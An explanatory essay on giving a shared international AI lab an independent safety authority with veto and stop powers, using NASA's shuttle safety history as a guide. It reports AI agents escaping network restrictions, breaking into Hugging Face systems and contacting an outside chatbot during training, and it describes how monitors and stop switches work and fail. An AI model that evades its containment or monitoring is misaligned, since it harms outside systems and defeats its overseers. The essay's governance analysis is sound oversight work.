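# Independence and veto power of an internal safety authority in an international AI lab

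## What is an internal safety authority, and why would a shared AI lab need one?

An internal safety authority is a body inside an AI laboratory whose only task is to judge whether the laboratory's work is safe, and which can block or stop that work. Such a body is hardest to design for an international AI lab, which several states would own and govern together to train and run frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A governing board of member-state representatives would make the political decisions. Management, made up of a director and staff, would run the lab and be responsible for its schedule and results. The safety authority would work alongside management without reporting to it.

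No international AI lab is operating yet. The closest candidate is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), lists €800 million from private partners over five years and a planned 100 million hours of chip time a year from the states, enough to run about 11,000 chips continuously. EFAI's legal body still awaits approval, and work is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is doubtful that EFAI will reach the frontier on that budget. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates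 that a European lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

Proposals for a shared lab differ most in what they would do about everyone else's AI. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a lab that would collaborate with industry and leave companies free to keep building AI. They take the name and the idea of pooled resources from CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Chatham House describes CERN as both an international institution and a laboratory, and its main job has been to supply very expensive hardware. They base the way their lab would work on ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme directors have wide freedom in choosing projects, and add in-house research teams. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies that would gradually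 absorb the remaining frontier projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that nine founding countries jointly build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all economically useful work) and agree to ban frontier training outside their project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would bind everyone else.

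### What the authority would act on

Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Over weeks or months, software running on many thousands of chips adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model does well on the data and tasks its makers have chosen. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. It is external when people outside the lab get access, and internal when the lab's own staff or systems use the model before, or without, any release.

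A model used only inside a lab can still do harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI got round network restrictions during internal training and security tests. The agents broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

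A safety authority would need two powers over these activities. It could use a veto to block any step that needs its permission, such as the start of a large training run, and a stop order to halt work already under way.

A safety body can formally hold both powers and still make no difference. It is captured when it is steered toward the interests of those it oversees or those who appoint it. Its members still vote, but they vote as the director or a home ministry would like. It is sidelined when its members keep their judgment and formal powers, but others make the decisions without them or before the members hear of them. For example, management would sideline the authority without breaking any release rule if it used a new model internally for three months and sent the authority the model's file only on the evening before release.

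### Why management and the paying states should not be the only judges

The argument for a separate safety authority is that the rest of the lab is there to make progress, and management is judged on it. A director who delivers a better model on time keeps the job and gets the next budget, while one who delays a training run has to explain why a hall full of chips is idle. The pressure is severe because so much money is involved. MacAskill, extrapolating from current trends, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

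The governing board's members represent the public, but they may not correct for this because the states on the board are also the investors. Under MacAskill's plan, these states would receive profits in proportion to what they put in and would also vote on when to deploy. The European proposals instead promise a return in competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and a minister who has defended the expense at home will want to see it.

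Evidence of danger in an AI model is usually ambiguous when the lab has to decide whether to go ahead. A worrying test result may reflect a real tendency in the model or a badly built test, and finding out which takes time. People who stand to gain from going ahead will tend to settle such doubts in favour of doing so, while sincerely believing they weighed the matter fairly. Much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the lab, including citizens of countries with no seat on the board. Someone with no stake in the schedule should therefore judge safety alongside those who decide how fast to proceed. That person needs more than the right to warn, because the interested parties can discuss a warning and still go ahead.

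A monopoly would make it somewhat easier for a lab to delay, because no rival would be close behind. This is a large part of the idea's appeal to both MacAskill and Hausenloy and colleagues. Hausenloy and colleagues say that their consortium would stop building whenever it could not prove a system safe. But the lab would still face political pressure to deliver, and there would also be no outside experts who run comparable models and could say that management has misread a result.

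The argument establishes that a bias exists, but not how large it is or how well a separate body corrects it. Judging either requires evidence from institutions that have tried using one.

### Why an outside regulator may be unable to stop the lab

A separate body that judges safety can be outside the lab, as national regulators are for power stations and medicines. The host country's AI regulator could conceivably fill this role, but the law of international organisations makes this difficult when several states create the lab by treaty.

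States usually give the organisations they create immunity from national jurisdiction, so that the host country cannot use its courts and police to control an organisation that belongs to all its members. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, which many later agreements draw on, protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that protection, and makes its premises inviolable. CERN has similar protection in Switzerland and France.

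Suppose a national regulator ordered such a lab to halt a training run. The lab might well have a duty to respect local law, since host agreements commonly include one. But inspectors could not enter without the lab's consent, and no local court could fine it or enforce the order, so the regulator would have to rely on the lab to comply voluntarily.

An international lab's immunity has limits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the general American statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. A lab that sold access to its models might therefore face suits in American courts, unless its own treaty gave it stronger protection. Immunity also depends on legal form. EFAI's founders have chosen a type of consortium that exists under EU law, so the immunity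 problem is much smaller for them. MacAskill's project would contract out development to companies, and a contractor does not ordinarily share its client's immunity. Founders can also write an exception into the treaty, as the states behind the fusion project ITER did when they accepted French nuclear safety law. Where they do not, the power to order a stop has to exist inside the lab, and without a safety authority to hold it, only management and the governing board would have it.

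There is also a practical reason to put the authority inside the lab. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished system comes too late, because a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, and that someone must be able to abort a run at the first signs of danger. That requires people who can see the run as it happens. Being present doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they see, however, since the engineers who missed the meaning of the traffic in the OpenAI episode were on the spot.

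### What the authority is not

People use the word "oversight" for several weaker or different arrangements, and most plans for a joint lab include at least one of them.

An advisory panel gives opinions that decision-makers may ignore. EFAI has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. An auditor examines and reports. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They take control to mean being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. It also includes being accountable for failing to do so.

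An outside regulator may have the power to forbid, but it belongs to a different institution from the lab. Belfield proposes pairing his joint project with an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The idea has some political support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for pursuing such an inspectorate instead of a joint lab, on the grounds that political agreement can come first and technical detail later,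 as with the EU's AI Act. If a joint lab is created, such an agency could usefully check that the lab's own authority is working, though it would still depend on the treaty for the right to enter the lab.

A technical shutdown device differs from a safety authority. Under MacAskill's proposal, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the project. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop). A kill switch provides technical control, while the safety authority is meant to provide institutional control and is of little use unless the switch works.

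The recent proposals offer little on a safety body with its own veto. Petropoulos and colleagues propose two independent expert boards, one for the lab's mission and one for scaling and deployment, but these give guidance, and the member countries keep ultimate control. Forethought's note includes no separate safety body and leaves major decisions, including deployment, to a two-thirds vote of states. Training runs are not on its list of major decisions, so they would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone with 52% of the votes.

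MacAskill adds that development would follow a scaling policy, a set of rules tying safeguards to a model's capabilities, and that adopting this policy would take a two-thirds vote. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular run complied with it. His voting rules also create vetoes. The United States could block a deployment alone, and any four of the nine founders could do so together, because two-thirds of the founders must agree. But governments would hold these vetoes and could use them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

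### Three forms of independence

To judge management's work, the authority has to be independent of management. NASA gives a good breakdown of independence in its rules for independent verification and validation, in which a separate team re-checks the software for a space mission. The rules follow a standard from the engineering association IEEE and require three kinds of independence.

Technical independence means the checkers did not help build the system and form their own understanding of the problem, because people close to a design overlook its subtler errors. Managerial independence means the checkers work in a separate organisation from the developers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report their findings without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so nobody can end an awkward inquiry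 by moving its money elsewhere.

In an AI lab, the technical requirement would call for the authority's own staff to test the model themselves rather than rely on management's test reports. Financial independence would therefore have to include guaranteed computing time. Without it, even an authority with a generous salary budget would have to ask management for the computing power to run its tests.

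NASA's rules for its software checkers fit an international lab imperfectly. The checkers find and report problems, but others decide what to do, so the rules cover how to protect the checkers' judgment and offer little on how to make it binding. The rules are also written for checkers who need protection from a single developer, whereas in an international lab the member states have an interest in the outcome too. Even if management could not touch the safety authority's budget, all of the money might still come from a governing board impatient for results. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision must not depend on the decision going through. This condition protects the individual against pressure from both management and the member states.

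### The objection that safety belongs to the engineers

Many engineers would dislike this arrangement. They would argue that safety is a property of the design, that only the people doing the design can secure it, and that a separate office diffuses responsibility. The builders look less hard for faults because looking has become someone else's job, the office signs off on things it understands less well than the builders do, and after an accident each side can blame the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some people in the AI industry took a related position in response to the September 2026 calls for a slower pace. They said companies should get the engineering right internally and let independent evaluators ask the questions, much as financial auditors do.

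Engineers should be responsible for the safety of what they build, but this does not rule out a separate authority. The nuclear industry has long accepted both ideas. The first of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) assigns prime responsibility for safety to whoever runs the facility, and the second calls for an independent regulatory body. The two are usually combined through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The engineers have to write it, which keeps the work and the burden of proof with them, and the authority decides only whether the argument is good enough. The lab's rules should state explicitly that the engineers and their director remain answerable for the consequences after the authority approves.

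Rules of that kind assign blame more easily than they change behaviour. An engineer who knows that a second check is coming may do the first one slightly less carefully, despite the rules. The authority can partly guard against this by sending weak safety cases back instead of repairing them. This will make it unpopular with people under deadline, which is one more reason they should have no say over its staff or budget.

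## What could the authority block, and how would a stop be carried out?

A veto needs to apply at stages set in advance, because otherwise management can always argue that it does not need to ask permission yet. Nuclear builders call such a stage a hold point, and work waits there for written permission to continue. A frontier model passes through at least five stages that could be hold points: the start of pre-training, the end of pre-training, first use inside the lab, each grant of important new permissions to the model, and release. Between hold points, the authority would have to rely on stop orders.

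Companies already recognise some of these stages. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing as promising practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by whether they apply to research, internal deployment or external deployment. In a shared lab, the safety authority, rather than management, would decide whether a model may pass from one stage to the next.

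### Hold points in the life of a model

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Before it begins, management would submit the planned size of the run, a forecast of the abilities the model will gain, the test results that would make the lab stop, and a plan for protecting the weights (the numerical settings that make up the model). The authority has no model to test yet, so it can only judge whether the forecast is credible and the preparations adequate. Refusing by mistake leaves expensive chips idle, while approving by mistake may do no harm for weeks. By then, however, the lab has spent the money, and every later refusal is harder to make.

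Forecasts of this kind are unreliable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. She therefore proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. On a run that ends with 64 times the effective compute of the last tested model, those rules would produce six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. She also proposes setting the thresholds for reporting well below those for pausing, to give decision-makers time to act.

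After pre-training, the lab usually turns to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Management would submit capability test results and a safety case for the training environment, and the authority would decide whether that environment could contain the model if it misbehaved. This hold point matters even though the model is unfinished and nobody is using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during training and testing. A wrong refusal delays the lab but leaves it with the saved model, while a wrong approval may let a model reach other people's computers before anyone has properly examined its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier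 reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

Internal deployment gives the model access to the lab's own work. Management would submit tests of whether the model follows its instructions as intended, a plan for monitoring it, and a list of the people and systems that will use it. The authority would decide who may use it and for what. If the authority mistakenly approved a model that writes the lab's code, the model could damage its successor or the tests the authority relies on. A mistaken refusal would deprive researchers, including safety researchers, of their best tool.

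A lab that monitors models after approval must decide who responds to an alarm. For models that work unattended for long stretches, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is quick and probably sensible for small matters. But the user, who has an unfinished task, then decides whether to continue, so a shared lab should also send serious alarms to the authority.

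New permissions matter because a model's danger depends on what it can reach. Hastings-Woodhouse assigns both new permissions and the training of new models to her project's board. Management would submit logs of the model's behaviour under narrower permissions and show that it can withdraw the new ones. A lab grants small permissions all day, and reviewing each one would bring work to a halt. The rules could instead name a few that always need a release, such as internet access, the right to change training code or monitoring software, and the right to start other agents. Management could still get around a short list by granting many small permissions that add up, so the authority would need to review the total from time to time. Mistakes in granting permissions are usually easy to correct if someone notices them, but much harder if the model has used its access to obtain more.

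Before release, the safety case has to cover misuse by outsiders as well as the model's own behaviour. The authority would decide whether the model may be released, to whom and with which safeguards. A lab can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Handing the weights to a member government should therefore count as release, even if the public never sees the model. The pressure to approve is greatest at this stage because a mistaken refusal withholds a finished product from people who would benefit. Companies do sometimes delay a release despite this pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't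 quite meet the bar" when weighed against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

### Two published designs

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal assumes that the United States government has brought AGI development under its direct control, though she takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or refuse key decisions. At each formal checkpoint, the project would have to present a safety case and win the support of a supermajority of the board to proceed, so a minority with serious doubts could hold up the work. A risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Internal auditors would examine how well the risk managers were doing their job.

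Her project could also pause between checkpoints. Leaders could order a pause, and any member of staff could start one, though whether workers use such a right in practice has to be judged from evidence in other industries. Someone who wanted to object without pausing the project could use a dissent channel, where a surrogate would argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

For urgent warnings, she looks to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send intelligence about imminent threats to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified report she cites, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. A shared lab would do better to let staff send warnings straight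 to the safety authority, because a relay office under management could hold them back.

In Rosenbacke and colleagues' design, each consequential decision would have a named owner, and the lab would record the evidence and any objections before acting. The record would also state whether the lab could still stop and undo the decision, and it would name anyone who overrode a warning. A supervisor inside the lab would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor could halt any action on a short published list. The lab would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A lab that built a new version every three weeks but needed eight weeks to check it would need to explain the gap.

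An international lab would need both designs, which differ in what happens when nobody acts. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the work does not go ahead unless a majority of the board approves it. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' scheme, a decision-owner in the lab approves the work, and it proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes. Requiring board approval is the safer default at the five hold points, where the lab knows weeks ahead that a decision is coming and has time to prepare a case. But a board could not vote on everything an agent does in an afternoon, so a supervisor who can issue a stop order is more realistic for those actions.

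### What rests on national law

Much of this could move to a multinational lab with little change. The lab's internal rules can require safety cases, tests at fixed increases in compute, and decision records, and can give staff the right to start a pause, but they cannot give these measures legal force. Hastings-Woodhouse's board draws its authority from Congress, and her protections for dissenters would extend American whistleblower statutes. An international lab's founding treaty would have to grant the veto, and its staff regulations would have to protect objectors and let them appeal to a tribunal outside the lab. Such appeals have a precedent, since staff of CERN and the IAEA already take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization.

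The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues relies less on any one country. For now, it asks labs only to publish, which an international lab could do without anyone's permission. Later, a contract would give an outsider control of the stop, and finally the law would make the stop binding. But a contract with a lab that is immune from lawsuits is worth little unless it also sends disputes to arbitration, and the treaty would again have to take the place of national legislation in the final step.

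Treaties are slow to amend, which would help protect the authority's veto but make it hard to keep the list of dangerous abilities up to date. The founders could therefore put the veto in the treaty itself and the list, with its thresholds, in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances works somewhat like this, as its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new agreement.

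The supermajority rule is harder to apply to an international lab. On Hastings-Woodhouse's board, the minority holding up the work would be experts worried about risk. If member states chose the experts, the minority might be two governments' appointees who wanted to slow a project that favoured a third government.

### How a stop order takes effect

Someone in the lab has to be able to carry out a stop order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of a model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control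 Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns.

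This last feature means that anyone who could disable the control system, including a member state's intelligence service, could halt the shared lab's research. It is still the right choice, because an outage would waste chip time, whereas a system that let jobs continue would give no protection once an attacker or a model had disabled it.

Control Room works by cutting off model output, which reinforcement learning needs at every step. Pre-training mostly processes a fixed set of text, so stopping it would probably require a different switch, perhaps in the software that assigns chips to jobs. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown procedures. An authority with access to only one of these controls might be unable to stop the model it was worried about. Data centres in several countries would make a stop harder, because each site would have to comply.

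The 35 seconds also start only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a failure on 20 September, before the company announced Control Room. An agent in training found a gap in a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee confirmed seeing it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Employees had to shut it down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

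OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the highest-priority alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed. A faster switch would have helped with the failed automatic stop, but not with hesitation by the people on duty. A shared lab could let the authority's duty officer stop a run directly, without any action by management, and require the authority's approval before the run restarts.

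The authority would also have to rehearse stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues count a stop as real only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, and OpenAI's automatic stop illustrates why. Monitoring is also a large expense for whoever funds the authority. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### What OpenAI's pauses left running

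OpenAI also paused work for longer periods in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it cut off frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to more secure environments.

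The September pause was broader. Stan reports that it covered all training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, and that OpenAI will never resume training the model that reached the chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to restart other training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause ended on 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that frontier training now takes place offline, and that a job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

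A stop order should state what may keep running. Halting tests along with training is prudent if the tests allowed the model to escape, but then the lab cannot learn much about what went wrong. The authority might allow tests in an isolated environment while the main training run is on hold, and it should never switch off the monitors.

OpenAI did not name the person who ordered the August pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The teams on duty can pause a job, but the leaders who weigh safety against the schedule also have considerable influence over when work resumes. The 2026 pauses show that a company can stop its most valuable work when its leaders are alarmed, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if only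 a safety body were alarmed.

### Would the authority have too much power?

Giving a handful of unelected experts the power to halt the world's most advanced AI project would itself be a dangerous concentration of power, especially if the lab had a monopoly. They might block a model because they disliked the governments that would benefit from it, or trade their approval for influence over the lab's research.

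The usual reply is to limit the authority's mandate to technical safety and let it withhold approval but not give orders. It could not choose the lab's goals, distribute the profits or use a model for its own ends, so corrupt members could cause delay but could not seize the technology. Without the authority, someone else would still hold the power to order a stop, as two bills in the US Congress illustrate. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with the companies.

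The ban on giving commands is fairly easy to write down, but the authority could still use its veto to bargain. For example, it could set policy without giving a command by signaling that it would approve a release if the lab dropped a military project.

Confining the authority to technical questions is harder still. Experts can estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of escaping control, but whether that risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research is a question of values. The risk of misuse depends on who the users are, so finding a model safe in the hands of six member states but not a seventh is a foreign policy judgment. Management may also argue that a delay would let a less careful rival outside the lab get ahead, and it could be right. The authority would have to make a geopolitical judgment to weigh that argument, but if it ignores the argument, its caution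 may make the world less safe. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the tracking of adversaries to a separate division, which spares the technical experts that task but does not settle whose view should prevail.

The founders could limit the authority's discretion by having the governing board set the acceptable level of risk in advance. The authority would then decide only whether the evidence showed that the lab had met it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed beforehand so that nobody has to choose one in a panic. This works well when the trigger is observable, such as a model reaching the internet, but badly for most of the serious risks, where the trigger is a probability that nobody knows how to calculate. The authority would keep a good deal of discretion over those risks, whatever its mandate said. Requiring it to give written reasons, and barring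 it from imposing conditions unrelated to the stated hazard, would make abuse easier to spot.

The limited mandate is therefore most convincing for training and containment, where the main question is whether the safeguards work. At release, political and safety questions are so hard to separate that the governing board has a legitimate claim to take part, although this gives the investing states a say again just when they most want approval.

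## What did NASA learn from Challenger and Columbia about safety offices?

NASA has tried since the 1960s to keep safety staff independent inside an organisation with a schedule to meet. In that time it lost two space shuttles, each with seven people on board, and after each loss investigators published a frank account of what the safety staff had been doing. Because NASA belongs to one government, its history is a better guide to pressure from management than to pressure from member states.

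### The silent safety program

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had argued by teleconference that the rings might not seal in the cold, and managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". It found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. Witnesses testified for many hours without mentioning the safety staff.

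NASA had few safety staff before the Challenger accident. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. After declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, NASA had let some of these offices shrink while the numbers of flights and faults were rising, apparently because it expected routine flights to need less checking.

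As a result, nobody compiled figures that NASA already had. The O-rings in the main booster joints were damaged on one of the first nine shuttle flights, and on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last.

NASA even had a formal stop in place, but the booster project controlled both the stop and the power to override it. In April 1985 a ring in a different booster joint lost 0.171 inches of material, when engineers had predicted at most 0.070. Marshall responded by placing a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly, on the next six flights. The booster project's manager waived it each time. Marshall did not tell the two levels of management above it about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to, and no one outside the project noticed.

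### Why the 1986 office changed so little

In July 1986 NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the Administrator, the agency's chief. This formally met most of what the Rogers Commission had asked for. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the new office had made so little difference. Its head set policy and gave advice, but did not command the safety staff at the field centres where the work was done. Those staff still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed this out in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it by 2003.

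NASA programme managers "bought" safety services from the centres, so a programme with less money got less safety work, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers who bought their work. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles at once across the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch he organised the safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

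A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model designed for objects hundreds of times smaller, and the safety staff did not challenge them. The Columbia board found that safety staff attended all the relevant meetings but were largely silent. It attributed their silence to a lack of analysts of their own rather than to timidity. They could either sign off on the program's engineering or argue in committee against people who nearly always had more information.

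The shuttle also flew safely 87 times between the two accidents with the same weak safety offices. Accident investigators start from a failure and look for defects that might explain it. They showed that NASA's safety office was in no position to assess the danger from the foam, but they cannot show that a stronger office would have understood it in time.

### How accepted faults became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded after years of studying the records that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. This is more worrying than the common explanation, that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

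The booster's designers expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, some did, and it eroded a ring. Engineers found a plausible cause and ran tests suggesting that a ring could lose nearly twice as much material and still seal. They recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. After several rounds, a fault that would have alarmed everyone in 1980 had become familiar. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The Rogers Commission had described much the same sequence as a series of failures. NASA and its contractor did not recognise the problem, then did not fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, however, each step looked reasonable to competent people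 at the time. Managers came to accept foam strikes in a similar way. The shuttle's requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but foam came off on flight after flight without disaster, and managers began to see it as a maintenance problem.

If Vaughan is right, changing who safety officers report to can leave the main problem unsolved. Officers who trained with the engineers, read the same reports and attend the same reviews may well accept the same gradual change in what counts as acceptable risk, without being pressured. Distance can also leave safety staff with too little information. In a 1990 article Vaughan argued that this was true of NASA's outside advisers, who were autonomous, while its internal safety offices had access to information but depended on the people they watched. The main outside body was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a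 fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked into the design of the booster joint. In 1996 the panel also reported no unacceptable new risks from a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company. Three years later another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

The same drift could easily happen with AI models. Suppose a model tries to get around its monitoring in one test out of a thousand, the lab finds a plausible explanation, and the safety authority approves the model with extra safeguards. If the next model does it in three tests, people would naturally compare that with one, when they should compare it with the zero everyone expected at the start. The authority could guard against this by writing down before each training run what would count as an anomaly,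 and by requiring anyone who wants to relax a limit to argue against the original one.

Normalisation is much easier to recognise after an accident, though. Engineers have to accept some surprises to finish anything, and most of these turn out to be harmless. Vaughan's theory explains how engineers come to accept a bad baseline, but officials can't reliably use it to tell which anomaly is dangerous when they have to decide.

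### The technical authority

The Columbia board's first organisational recommendation, numbered 7.5-1, was to transfer responsibility for technical requirements from the Shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. In Warwick's report on the findings, board member Stephen Turcotte says, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the standards, be the only body able to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Giving it the power to define anomalies was the closest the board came to a structural solution to the problem Vaughan described, because the project would no longer control its own baseline. The investigators had seen a similar division of powers work in the Navy's submarine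 safety programme, SUBSAFE, according to a transcript published by the Department of Energy. Recommendation 7.5-2 asked for the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct line authority over the whole Shuttle safety organisation.

NASA had already begun setting up a separate body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose experts investigate technical problems independently of the programmes. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reported that the centre had handled 49 requests in its first six months, including at least two from anonymous informants. It had a budget of $45 million, and one of its leaders said it had authority to "stop a flight". Requests were arriving at a rate of 200 a year, and its head, Ralph Roe, expected to need more money. The centre gives NASA a second set of analysts, which the safety staff lacked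 in 2003, but it investigates only selected problems and does not control the requirements.

The Independent Technical Authority began work in 2005 under the chief engineer. He issued warrants to senior experts, each responsible for a system or a technical discipline. A project needed the relevant expert's approval to depart from a standard. The warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of command, but they relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects, for much of their information.

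In a report published by SpaceRef, an outside task group that NASA had convened to check its response to Columbia concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. But Kestenbaum (2005) reported that some members personally believed NASA was still suffering from "smugness substituting for knowledge". At a NASA conference that year, a technical assistant on the space station programme said the changes had not reached people below the management level (*Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change*, 2005). NASA had set up the new authority fairly quickly, but changing how people treated engineers who raised awkward concerns was evidently going to take longer.

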